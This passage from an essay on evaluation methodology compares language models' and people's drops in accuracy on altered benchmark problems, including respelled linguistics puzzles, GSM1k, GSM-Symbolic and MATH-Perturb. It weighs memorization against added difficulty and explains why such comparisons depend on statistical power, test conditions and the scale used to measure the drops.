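| All | 21.7% | 16.0% | −5.7 | −12.8 |

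Human data exist for only six of this benchmark's 82 problems, all of them easy. The trial measured accuracy but not how long a person needs to solve a problem, because nobody could submit an answer in under half an hour.

After adjusting for the number of people who got each problem, Khouja and colleagues estimate that respelling lowered people's scores by 5.8 points, with a standard error of 3.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 0.3, and the P value is 0.059. They call the drop statistically significant based on another test, which gave P = 0.041. That test was one-sided, so it could detect only a loss, and a two-sided version would give about 0.08. These results suggest a modest loss but don't establish one.

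Some of the loss may have little to do with reasoning. People with the respelled version tended to give up sooner (P = 0.071, again one-sided), perhaps because the words looked harder. Two medalists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the problems and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them. Both found the new spellings disorienting, but unlike beginners, they already knew how the original languages were spelled.

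Whether the models lost more than the people depends on which figure one uses. In the appendix, the models' average on these six problems falls from 27.8% to 15.0%, a loss of 12.8 points, which is just outside the human interval. In the main text, it falls from 45% to 37%, which Khouja and colleagues give as a loss of 8.6 points, well inside the interval. The two figures presumably come from different sets of models. Khouja and colleagues also report that reasoning models lost about as much as people did.

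The results for individual languages are more suggestive than the averages. Models lost the most on Ligurian and Warlpiri, the only two languages on which people did better after respelling. If respelling hurt both models and people by making problems harder, their losses should tend to occur on the same problems. But each human score comes from only about 14 people. On Ligurian, both groups also scored below the 28.6% expected from guessing, so only Warlpiri offers a useful contrast.

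If people's scores do fall less than models' scores, this suggests that models depend more on the familiar spelling. But the fall in people's scores isn't a pure measure of difficulty. It is a cleaner measure here than in base 9 arithmetic, because a monolingual English speaker has no practice in Kabyle to lose, but English does help with some of the original problems. The Umbrian problem, for example, includes Latin words such as *populum* and *urbs*, which resemble "population" and "urban". And if people made less effort because the altered words looked strange, their scores would fall by more than the added difficulty alone would cause.

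### No significant difference is not equal difficulty

The main regression found no significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05, but that doesn't show that the two versions are equally hard. The results are also compatible with people losing nearly 12 points, about as much as the models lose in the appendix. The trial was too small to reliably detect a loss of the size it estimated. If respelling really lowers people's scores by 5.8 points, a trial like this one would give P below 0.05 a little less than half the time.

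A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. With few participants or widely scattered scores, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so a weak study is more likely than a strong one to produce a finding of "no effect". Showing equal difficulty, like showing parity between GPT-4 and people on letter strings, requires ruling out any difference too large to ignore. If the limit were 5 points in either direction, the whole confidence interval would have to lie between −5 and 5, and an interval from −12 to 0.3 does not.

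Showing that people lose less than 5 points would take many more participants than this trial had. If the true difference were zero and scores varied as much as they did here, about 680 participants would give a four-in-five chance of a 95% interval within 5 points of zero. That result would be useful if a model lost 59 points, as on the Japanese problem, but much less so if it lost 8, because the limit on people's loss has to be small compared with the gap it is meant to explain.

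A larger trial wouldn't help if nearly everyone still scored close to chance, and only half of the participants in the LingOly-TOO trial scored above it. The easy entailments had the opposite problem. Almost everyone got them right, so the effect of content in percentage points must have been small, and Lampinen and colleagues found no significant effect (P = 0.20). Their estimate is extremely imprecise, however. Its 95% interval runs from unbelievable content making the odds of a correct answer about 180 times lower to making them three times higher. On the same entailments, the models were less confident when the correct conclusion contradicted common belief, even though their accuracy hardly changed.

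## Rewritten mathematics problems and checks for equal difficulty

Benchmark makers in mathematics also rewrite old problems, because models may have seen the published ones in training. The new problems may also be harder, which would confound the comparison. Much of the debate concerns GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

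### GSM1k: new problems written to match

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that the data company Scale AI paid people to write without help from language models. To match the distribution of step counts in GSM8K, the researchers counted the calculations marked in its published solutions. They showed each writer three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and asked for a new one with that number. The new answers were slightly larger on average, so the researchers discarded problems until the answer sizes matched GSM8K's as closely as possible.

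Zhang and colleagues then compared the difficulty of the two sets by testing 14 people who hadn't written any of the problems. In 15 minutes, these people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. This is possibly because the researchers had dropped every new problem on which a second solver disagreed with the writer, about a third of the first drafts. Doing so removed faulty problems, but probably some hard ones too.

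The human test is small, with about 57 solved problems from one set and 61 from the other. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 fewer GSM1k problems solved per person to 1.1 more, so the new problems could still be a little harder. The test also measured speed, while the models' scores measure accuracy without a time limit.

In another check, 19 people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of groups of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. But problems that look alike aren't always equally hard. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on text from before GSM8K came out, scored similarly on the two sets. Models this old probably solved few problems in either set, which would hide a difference in difficulty.

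Some models did much worse on GSM1k and others hardly changed.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| CodeLlama-70b | 47.8% | 45.4% | 2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 |

The strongest models of mid-2024, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop, and several Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. This variation is better evidence than the human test. If GSM1k were simply harder, models with similar GSM8K scores should lose similar amounts, but Yi-6B-Chat lost more than three times as much as CodeLlama-70b. Each drop has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so one such pair proves little, but nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k. (The study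 describes its significance tests as two-sided, but the P values in its results table are one-sided, so the smaller drops are less certain than they look.)

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Partial memorization of GSM8K would explain this, whereas extra difficulty in GSM1k would not. The correlation is modest and has clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems or solutions without using the test itself.

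Memorization also accounts for only a small part of the scores. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved about half of the new problems, which it can't have seen.

### GSM-Symbolic: new names and numbers

Changing only the names and numbers in a problem seems a safer way to keep the difficulty constant. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems. On the original problems, 21 of the models scored toward the high end of their range on the new sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that GSM8K problems might have leaked into the training data, and hypothesized that the models imitate solutions they have seen and can't reason logically.

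This reading assumes that the new numbers are no harder to work with. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they chose ranges close to those in GSM8K. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov questioned this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, by examining the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper prints in full. In the original problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 62 toys in all, and the solver has to find the number of balls, which is 14. The template draws a total between 100 and 500 and a number of balls between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original problem.

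The table shows worked solutions to the original problem, a version with eight more blocks (and a total eight higher, so the answer is still 14), and a version with numbers from the template's ranges.

| Step | Original | 31 changed to 39 and 62 to 70 | Numbers from the template's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks plus animals | 31 + 8 = 39 | 39 + 8 = 47, one carry | 57 + 68 = 125, two carries |
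| Add the rings | 39 + 9 = 48, one carry | 47 + 9 = 56, one carry | 125 + 46 = 171, one carry |
| Subtract from the total | 62 − 48 = 14, one borrow | 70 − 56 = 14, one borrow | 296 − 171 = 125, no borrow |

Changing 31 to 39 adds a carry but doesn't change the reasoning, the answer or the length of any number in the problem. The template's own ranges also make most of the numbers longer.

To test whether extra digits and carries matter, Ivanova and colleagues gave two of the models plain addition questions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each extra digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.66 and each carry by 0.81. On their fitted curve, an extra carry in a two-digit sum raises the model's error rate only from about 0.3% to 0.4%. For Phi-3.5-mini, the effect of carries wasn't statistically significant, but longer numbers clearly lowered accuracy. Longer numbers in a rewritten problem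 are therefore a bigger concern than an occasional extra carry.

They then estimated how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic, from 88.0% to 82.1%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

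The close match for Phi-3.5-mini is probably partly luck, because it comes from one template, while the drop of 5.9 points is an average over 100 templates. If that template were typical, arithmetic errors would account for every problem the model got wrong, and none would come from misreading a question. The analysis shows that larger numbers could explain much of a small model's drop, but it doesn't show that they did.

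The drops also have to be larger than chance would produce. With only 100 original problems, a score of 88% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so even Phi-3.5-mini's drop could be chance. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, three did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. They then looked for a shared trend using one model from each of seven families. The overall drop was just significant when they used the largest model in each family (P = 0.047), but not when they used the smallest (P = 0.078). As with the respelled puzzles, a lack of significance doesn't show that two versions are equally hard.

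Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. They found a significant change for eight of the 20 models, compared with the one expected by chance. They also compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets and confirmed that those in GSM-Symbolic are larger.

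For each problem, they added up the base-10 logarithms of these numbers to measure how much arithmetic it involves. For the toy problem, the sum is 5.1 with the original numbers and 7.7 with the numbers in the last column of the table. After they adjusted for this measure, four of the eight changes were no longer significant, which left only four of the 20 models with a significant change. This doesn't prove that larger numbers caused all four of the changes that lost significance, because adjusting for a related factor also makes an estimate less precise.

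### MATH-Perturb: keeping the method or changing it

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American high school competition problems. The simple version can still be solved by the original method. The hard version changes the wording as little as possible, but the original method no longer works and a more difficult method is needed. Twelve doctoral students wrote the new versions, each with a different answer from the original.

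In one problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbors, so the answer is 1/12. Changing ten people to twelve would be a simple edit. In Huang and colleagues' hard edit, the three present in a set order, and consecutive presenters must sit next to each other. There are now 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three presenters in order. The second presenter can sit in any of the ten seats, and the first and third can sit on either side in two ways, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36.

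| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The drop from the original problems to the simple edits can test familiarity, because the method is the same in both, though the arithmetic may differ a little. The drop to the hard edits can't be used this way, because the annotators set out to make those problems harder, and even a solver that had memorized nothing would be expected to do worse on them. Huang and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign of greater difficulty, but they also conclude from them that models are biased toward the original patterns of reasoning. The drop alone isn't enough to tell how much is due to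 difficulty and how much to this bias.

Huang and colleagues' results on the simple edits include an unusually good control for difficulty, because MATH has a training part, which developers can use freely, and a test part, which they are supposed to leave out of training. On the training problems, MetaMath-13B scored 32.3% with the original wording and 7.3% after simple edits. On the test problems, it scored 5.2% and 7.8%. If simple edits made problems harder, its score should have fallen on the test problems too, although at 5.2% it had little room to fall. Llama-3.1-8B had more room, and it fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems but rose slightly on the test problems, from 24.3% to 26.1%. The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5 points on the training problems and 7 on the test problems, so its drop may have a cause other than familiarity with the training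 problems.

For the hard edits, wrong answers are more informative than accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered the new seating question with 1/12, the answer to the original. It was wrong in ten of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute three of those errors to treating the new condition as the old one. Across the benchmark, they examined 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed 40% and 25%, respectively, to memorization. The samples are small and the classifications depend on the researchers' judgment, but this analysis can distinguish a model that reuses an old method from one that tries a suitable method and makes a mistake.

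### Newer models

These scores for GSM1k and MATH-Perturb date from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show what the newest models can do. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 rerun of GSM-Symbolic with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The post treats the benchmark as saturated, meaning these models do its arithmetic too reliably for the benchmark to show much about them.

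Most of the post concerns another test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, which adds a clause that looks relevant but shouldn't change the answer. In the original study, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released these problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 generated new clauses for the rerun, and the three models showed drops similar to those in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117 of 945. For example, it rejected a statement that three of a basketball player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which might well lead a careful solver to change the total.

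On the approved problems, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, and no drop was significant. With 117 problems, the test could miss a real drop of a few points. A second model used as a checker also approved three times as many clauses. Still, the result suggests that much of the large drop came from ambiguous questions. An ambiguous clause changes the task because the solver has to guess what the questioner meant as well as do the arithmetic.

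### Which measure of difficulty to trust

Human solve rates are a better check on difficulty here than in base-9 arithmetic, where people have had more practice with the default, base 10. Most adults have never seen GSM8K, so its problems are as new to them as those in GSM1k. If they solve fewer of the GSM1k problems, those problems are probably harder, at least for people. However, Zhang and colleagues would have needed far more than 14 people to rule out a small difference, and for MATH-Perturb each solver would need to be good at competition mathematics.

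Step counts are easy to compute and, like description length, don't depend on which solvers are available. But two problems with the same steps can contain very different numbers, so Zhang and colleagues also matched the sizes of the answers. GSM-Symbolic kept the steps of every problem but made the arithmetic harder.

Expert ratings can identify a change of method that a step count might miss. MATH-Perturb relies on annotators' judgment to separate simple edits from hard ones. However, agreeing that two problems need the same method is a coarse check of equal difficulty, and an expert is unlikely to notice a difference that would lower a model's score by 3 or 4 points.

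Researchers can also estimate difficulty from how often other models solve a problem. This takes little effort even for thousands of problems, but it fails if those models trained on the same material as the model under test. Suppose that memorization raises every model's score on the original problems by 8 points. If a benchmark maker chooses new problems so that the reference models score the same on both sets, the new problems will be 8 points easier. A model that has memorized just as much will then show no gap, and the benchmark will not detect its memorization. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B avoid this problem because their training data could not have included GSM8K.

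Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, compared difficulty labels from people with labels from models. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a label from a model's internal activity, on 60 models. The labels for problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, came from people's results, while those for GSM8K problems came from language models' success rates. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human labels and 0.58 with the model-derived ones.

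Lugoloobi and Russell then followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through reinforcement learning. As the model improved at mathematics, the probes for human labels stayed about as accurate or improved, while the accuracy of the probes for model-derived labels fell in many layers, by up to half. They conclude that human labels provide a stable signal and that model-derived labels become misaligned as models improve.

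The labels did not change during the experiment, so "stability" refers to how well a probe could read them from the model. The two kinds of label also cover different problems. AMC problems probably vary more in difficulty than GSM8K problems, which would make them easier to rank regardless of who supplied the labels. A fairer comparison would collect both kinds of label for the same problems.

The GSM8K difficulty labels may also reflect training exposure shared by the models behind them. The labels are based on results from models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Zhang and colleagues tested several lesser-known models near the top of that ranking and found that many did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. If the labels include results from such models, a GSM8K problem may be labeled easy partly because the models had trained on it.

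## Fair conditions for comparing people with models

People's scores can show whether a variant is harder only if people and models took the test under comparable conditions. Otherwise, a difference between their scores may come from the instructions, the time allowed or the tools. Even under fair conditions, the conclusion can depend on how researchers subtract the four accuracy figures, one for people and one for models on each version of the task.

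### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, when they compared adults with infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies what they learned to machines and, like Wu and colleagues, relies on the distinction between competence and performance. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants an object floating without support, the infants stared at it longer than at an object resting on a surface, apparently because they had expected it to fall.

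Allowing for a solver's limits can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fairer, using examples from image recognition. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Networks can mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the picture that people can't see. When researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes that still fooled the networks also fooled people who saw the picture briefly. Another is to give people a machine's limitation. Some networks label a pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd than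 it sounds because they must choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same kind of list agreed with the networks more often than chance.

The remaining option is to give each solver a version of the task that suits it. For example, people can recognize a small piece of a photograph until it shrinks below a certain size, when their accuracy drops sharply. When researchers tested networks on pieces selected for people, the networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but it also dropped sharply when the pieces were selected for networks.

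For base-9 addition, researchers could put people under a model's limitation by asking them to answer immediately and without paper, which is roughly how GPT-4 had to answer with the plain prompt. They could instead suit the conditions to each solver, giving people paper and letting the model write out a chain of thought. Both comparisons are defensible, but they could easily give different results, so researchers have to say which one they made.

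### The cost of the test format

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much the format of a test can matter by testing the same ability in two ways. For grammar, they asked a model which of two sentences was more correct, "Rachelle had bought that chair" or the same sentence ending in "chairs". They also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking the question. For digit matrices, they either had the model write the answer or compared its probabilities for a list of possible answers.

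They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The less demanding method generally gave better results, and its lead, which they call the demand gap, tended to be larger for smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for grammar, digit matrices and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

Hu and Frank distinguish a task demand from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic. If the same demand lowers weaker solvers' scores more, then a demand that a counterfactual variant adds will lower people's and models' scores by different amounts, and subtracting the human drop from the model's drop won't remove that effect.

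Part of the gap on the puzzles and matrices may come from guessing. A model that chooses at random between the correct answer and the tempting one is right half the time, but a model that writes a random answer is almost never right. A model with no ability would therefore still show a demand gap. The grammar result doesn't have this problem, because both methods offer two options.

Unequal preparation can matter as much as format. Andrew Lampinen re-examined a test of verb agreement in which people had received training but the models had not. The test used sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man by the doors holds are old", where the solver has to match "are" with "keys" and "holds" with "man". Lampinen gave the models a short prompt with examples to make up for the missing training, and this changed the conclusion that people were better. The examples might teach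 a model the structure rather than show that it already knew it, but the same is true of the people's training.

### What to match and what to report

Many published human baselines leave out details needed to judge them. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, examined the human scores used to support claims that machines had outperformed people. For parts of SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, they found no report of how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them or how much their scores varied. One claim about image classification relied on results from a single person.

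Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, developers who have a human baseline should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and finds that they gave many of the details inconsistently. Wu and colleagues tested nobody in base 9, and a similar rule for counterfactual tasks would have required them to explain why.

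A difference in test conditions weakens a comparison most when it favors the side that did better. Lewis and Mitchell tried several prompts on the models and kept the one that worked best, while people got one set of instructions. This difference favored the models, which still did worse than people on the altered puzzles, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion.

The time and space to work are a greater concern. For the digit matrices, Lewis and Mitchell told GPT-4 to give only the answer, as briefly as possible. People solved ten matrices in a session expected to take less than 20 minutes, so they may have had time to try out several rules. GPT-4 beat people on the original matrices under these conditions, so the restriction can't have made the whole task impossible. But moving the blank adds work to some problems, which may hurt a solver more if it can't write anything down.

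Researchers should also check which tools people and models can use, since GPT-4 came close to human performance on shuffled alphabets when it could run code. For base-9 sums, the human equivalent would be a calculator with a base-9 setting. Researchers can allow such tools for both people and models or for neither, but if only one side has them, the comparison measures the effect of the tool.

Pay can affect how hard people try. Lewis and Mitchell paid a flat $6 for the matrices but added $1 for each correct answer on the story puzzles. Models don't get bored or tired, whereas people may put less effort into a version that looks strange, as some apparently did with the respelled language puzzles. A bonus for correct answers would reduce this risk.

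Researchers also have to decide which people to compare with the model. Cowley and colleagues advise choosing novices or experts according to the research question, reporting participants' experience, and never using members of the research team. In a test of base-8 arithmetic, a programmer who has worked in base 8 would poorly represent adults who have only used base 10.

Excluding a few participants rarely matters, and Lewis and Mitchell rejected only one of 301 people on the matrices and four of 263 on the letter strings. Dropping test items is riskier. Cowley and colleagues suggest screening out trials that would be too hard or frustrating for people, which makes sense for a general baseline. In a test of whether a variant is harder, however, such screening could remove the items on which people's scores fall most. Researchers should therefore set the rule for dropping items in advance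 and apply it to both versions.

### Are people the right standard?

Some researchers would object to using people as the standard at all. Webb and colleagues point out that human thinking combines separate processes, and there is no particular reason to expect abilities that occur together in people to occur together in a machine. Someone who is good at analogies can also count to 26, but a model that is good at them might not be able to. A variant could therefore give people no trouble but place a heavy extra demand on a model.

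On this view, the right standard is intrinsic difficulty, and the drop in human performance doesn't matter. If base-9 addition takes no more steps than base-10 addition, a model with a general method should do equally well in both, regardless of how well people do. Wu and colleagues took much the same position when they called human behavior largely irrelevant.

This standard is hard to apply because the number of steps depends on the procedure, and nobody knows which one GPT-4 used. A count also covers only the kinds of work that someone thought to include. Testing people can reveal other kinds, as when paraphrased stories turned out to be harder for them than the originals. Without human data, researchers may also rely on what they imagine people can do. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines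 against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

The best standard depends on the claim. The claim that GPT-4 relies partly on memorized decimal sums concerns only one model, so step counts and matched pairs such as rot-2 and rot-3 can test it without human data. Testing the claim that people adapt to new rules better than GPT-4 does requires measuring how much people's performance drops under the new rules, and a way to compare that drop with the model's.

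### The model's drop minus the human drop

Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the model's accuracy on the default and on the variant, and let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be people's. The difference between the two drops is

$$D = (m_0 - m_1) - (h_0 - h_1).$$

If $D$ is positive, the model lost more than people did. The digit matrices with the blank moved are a real example. The last column uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, or $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for accuracy $p$.

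| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | +5.6 | +0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | −33.3 | −1.54 |

People's drop is negative because they improved. $D$ is 33.3 − (−5.6) = 38.9 in percentage points and about 1.84 in log-odds. GPT-4 fell from 4.3 right answers per wrong one to 0.9, while people rose from 2.5 to 3.4. GPT-4 lost more by both measures.

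### When the scale reverses the answer

The two measures don't always agree. Suppose people's accuracy falls from 98% to 90% on some variant and a model's falls from 60% to 45%. These figures are invented but not unusual for a comparison between careful adults and a weak model.

| Measure of the drop | People | Model | Who drops more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 8 | 15 | The model |
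| Share of correct answers lost | 8% | 25% | The model |
| Log-odds | 1.69 | 0.61 | People |
| Extra steps that would explain it | 5.2 times as many | 1.6 times as many | People |

The model's accuracy falls by 15 percentage points and people's by 8. But people's error rate rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%, while the model's rises from 40% to 55%. The last row assumes that every step has the same risk of error, as in the earlier calculations for base 9.

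The correct scale depends on how extra work turns into errors. Suppose the variant doubles the number of steps and neither solver has memorized anything. A solver's accuracy on the variant is then the square of its accuracy on the default. People who start at 98% fall to 96%, and a model that starts at 60% falls to 36%. $D$ is 22 points, although the extra work is identical and practice plays no part. Using log-odds reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the model drops by 0.98 and people by 0.70.

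So a large positive $D$ in percentage points can appear for no better reason than that the model was less accurate to begin with.

An interaction is a case where the effect of one factor depends on another, such as when a change of rule lowers models' scores more than people's. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made the general point for research on memory that an interaction in scores need not reflect one in what the scores measure. Loftus imagined an experiment in which one group's recall fell further than another's between 5 and 20 seconds. A researcher would naturally report that this group forgot faster. Loftus then drew four possible curves relating the quality of a memory to the chance of recalling it. With two of them, the group whose recall fell further did forget faster. With the third, both groups forgot at the same rate, and with the fourth, the other group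 forgot faster.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain the problem with a 100-kilometer drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. They also checked textbooks, citations and journal articles and questioned psychologists, and found that most psychologists were still unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus's paper.

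Measuring response time instead of accuracy doesn't avoid this problem. In a standard model of quick decisions, slowing from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a much larger loss of efficiency than slowing from 600 to 650. An extra 2 seconds on a sum in base 9 could likewise reflect different losses for someone who adds quickly and someone who adds slowly.

### Floors and ceilings

The problem is most obvious near the ends of the scale. A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that a solver gets nearly everything right on both versions. A person given enough time could find base 9 twice as hard as base 10 and still score 100% on both. A floor effect occurs when scores are so low that they can't fall much further. In the memory study *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, for example, nine of the 20 people in one group scored zero after a week, which may have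 hidden faster forgetting in that group.

A model can score above zero on some tasks by guessing. GPT-4 scored 53.6% on openings for the swapped chessboard, where guessing would score 50%. If we assume that GPT-4 either knew each answer or guessed at random, it knew about 7% of the answers on the swapped board and 76% on the normal one. Its drop then grows from 34 points to 68. A human baseline on the same questions would need the same correction.

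Wagenmakers and colleagues argue that floors and ceilings are only a symptom of a broader problem, because a conclusion can depend on the scale even when every score is in the middle. Keeping scores away from 0% and 100% is still good practice, but it doesn't rule out this problem.

### Results that survive any scale

Some results hold on every scale that rises with accuracy. Loftus showed that these are the crossovers, where the order of the scores reverses. If $f$ converts accuracy to any such scale, the terms of $D$ can be rearranged as

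$$D = [f(m_0) - f(h_0)] + [f(h_1) - f(m_1)].$$

The first bracket is the model's lead over people on the default, and the second is people's lead over the model on the variant. For the digit matrices, GPT-4 led on the original (81.0% against 71.5%), and people led on the variant with the blank moved (77.1% against 47.7%). Both brackets are positive whatever $f$ is, so GPT-4 lost more on any scale. In the invented example, people lead on both versions, so the first bracket is negative and the second is positive. Whether the model lost more then depends on which bracket is larger in absolute value.

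This argument assumes that people and models can be measured on the same scale. They might need different scales, since reaching 80% accuracy could require more ability from one than from the other. The conclusion about the matrices would then rest on the fact that GPT-4's accuracy fell and people's didn't.

Hu and Frank's demand gap doesn't have this protection. Small and large models alike generally did better with the less demanding method, and only the size of the advantage differed. A different scale could therefore make the gap equal for models of all sizes. Their conclusion could still be right, but it depends on measuring the gap in log-odds.

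Researchers can also avoid the problem by making sure that both solvers start at the same level. If $m_0$ equals $h_0$, the first bracket is zero, and whichever solver scores lower on the variant has dropped more on any shared scale. Cowley and colleagues came close to this in an experiment on learning to recognize objects. They used made-up objects so that people couldn't rely on past experience. On easy trials with classes that both solvers had seen five times, people scored 94.6% and an image-recognition network scored 92.7%. With a class they had seen only once, people scored 95.8% and the network scored 54.4%, so the network dropped more on any reasonable scale.

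### Why both items and participants matter

Even a $D$ that holds on any scale could be due to chance. If all the answers to the digit matrices were independent, the margin of error on the 38.9 points would be about 4.5 points. But each person solved ten matrices, and someone who is good at the first few will probably be good at the others. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, ten of them carry about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. The margin of error on $D$ then grows to about 7 points, which is still far too small for chance to be a plausible explanation of the result.

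People scored 5.6 points higher when the blank was moved. The margin of error on that difference is about 3.4 points if their answers are independent, but 6.6 if they correlate at 0.3, in which case the rise could be due to chance. Different people also solved the two versions, so the group with the moved blank may just have been slightly better at matrix problems.

The same reasoning applies to test items. If 1,000 people each solve the same ten base-9 sums, the result will be very precise for those ten sums but may be wrong about base-9 addition in general, because two or three awkward sums could account for most of the drop. Only new items add much information. Asking a model the same question again adds little, especially at the setting Lewis and Mitchell used, where the model always picks its most probable next word.

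A mixed-effects regression handles both sources of variation at once. For solver $i$ and item $j$, with $p_{ij}$ as the chance of a correct answer, it could take the form

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 VM + (a_i + b_i V) + (c_j + d_j V).$$

$V$ is 1 for the variant and 0 for the default, and $M$ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The terms $a_i$ and $c_j$ allow some solvers to be better and some items to be easier, while $b_i$ and $d_j$ allow the effect of the rule change to vary across solvers and items. For a typical solver and item, $-\beta_3$ is then $D$ in log-odds. The regression assumes that log-odds are the right scale, so it doesn't solve the scale problem.

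Hu and Frank used a regression of this type, in which the effects of size and method could differ between the five model families. Webb and colleagues treated each answer as a separate data point and describe no terms for individual people or puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell also pooled answers this way to calculate their confidence intervals. Accounting for differences between people and puzzles is unlikely to overturn a gap as large as the one on the matrices, but it could easily matter for a gap of 5 points. When a study tests only GPT-4, we can learn more about GPT-4 by adding items, but not about language models in general.

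### A design for base-9 addition

The following experiment illustrates these requirements. It would test whether GPT-4's trouble with base 9 reflects the difficulty of the task, and whether people and newer models have the same trouble.

A fair comparison would test people and models on addition in bases 8, 9 and 10. Adding in base 8 takes about the same work as in base 9, and most adults have practiced neither. Language models are probably more familiar with base 8, since it appears more often in text. A difference between bases 8 and 9 that appears in models but not in people would therefore suggest that the models' performance depends on how often a task appears in text.

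The sums would come in sets of three, one for each base, with the same carries and the same written answer.

| Carries | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 |
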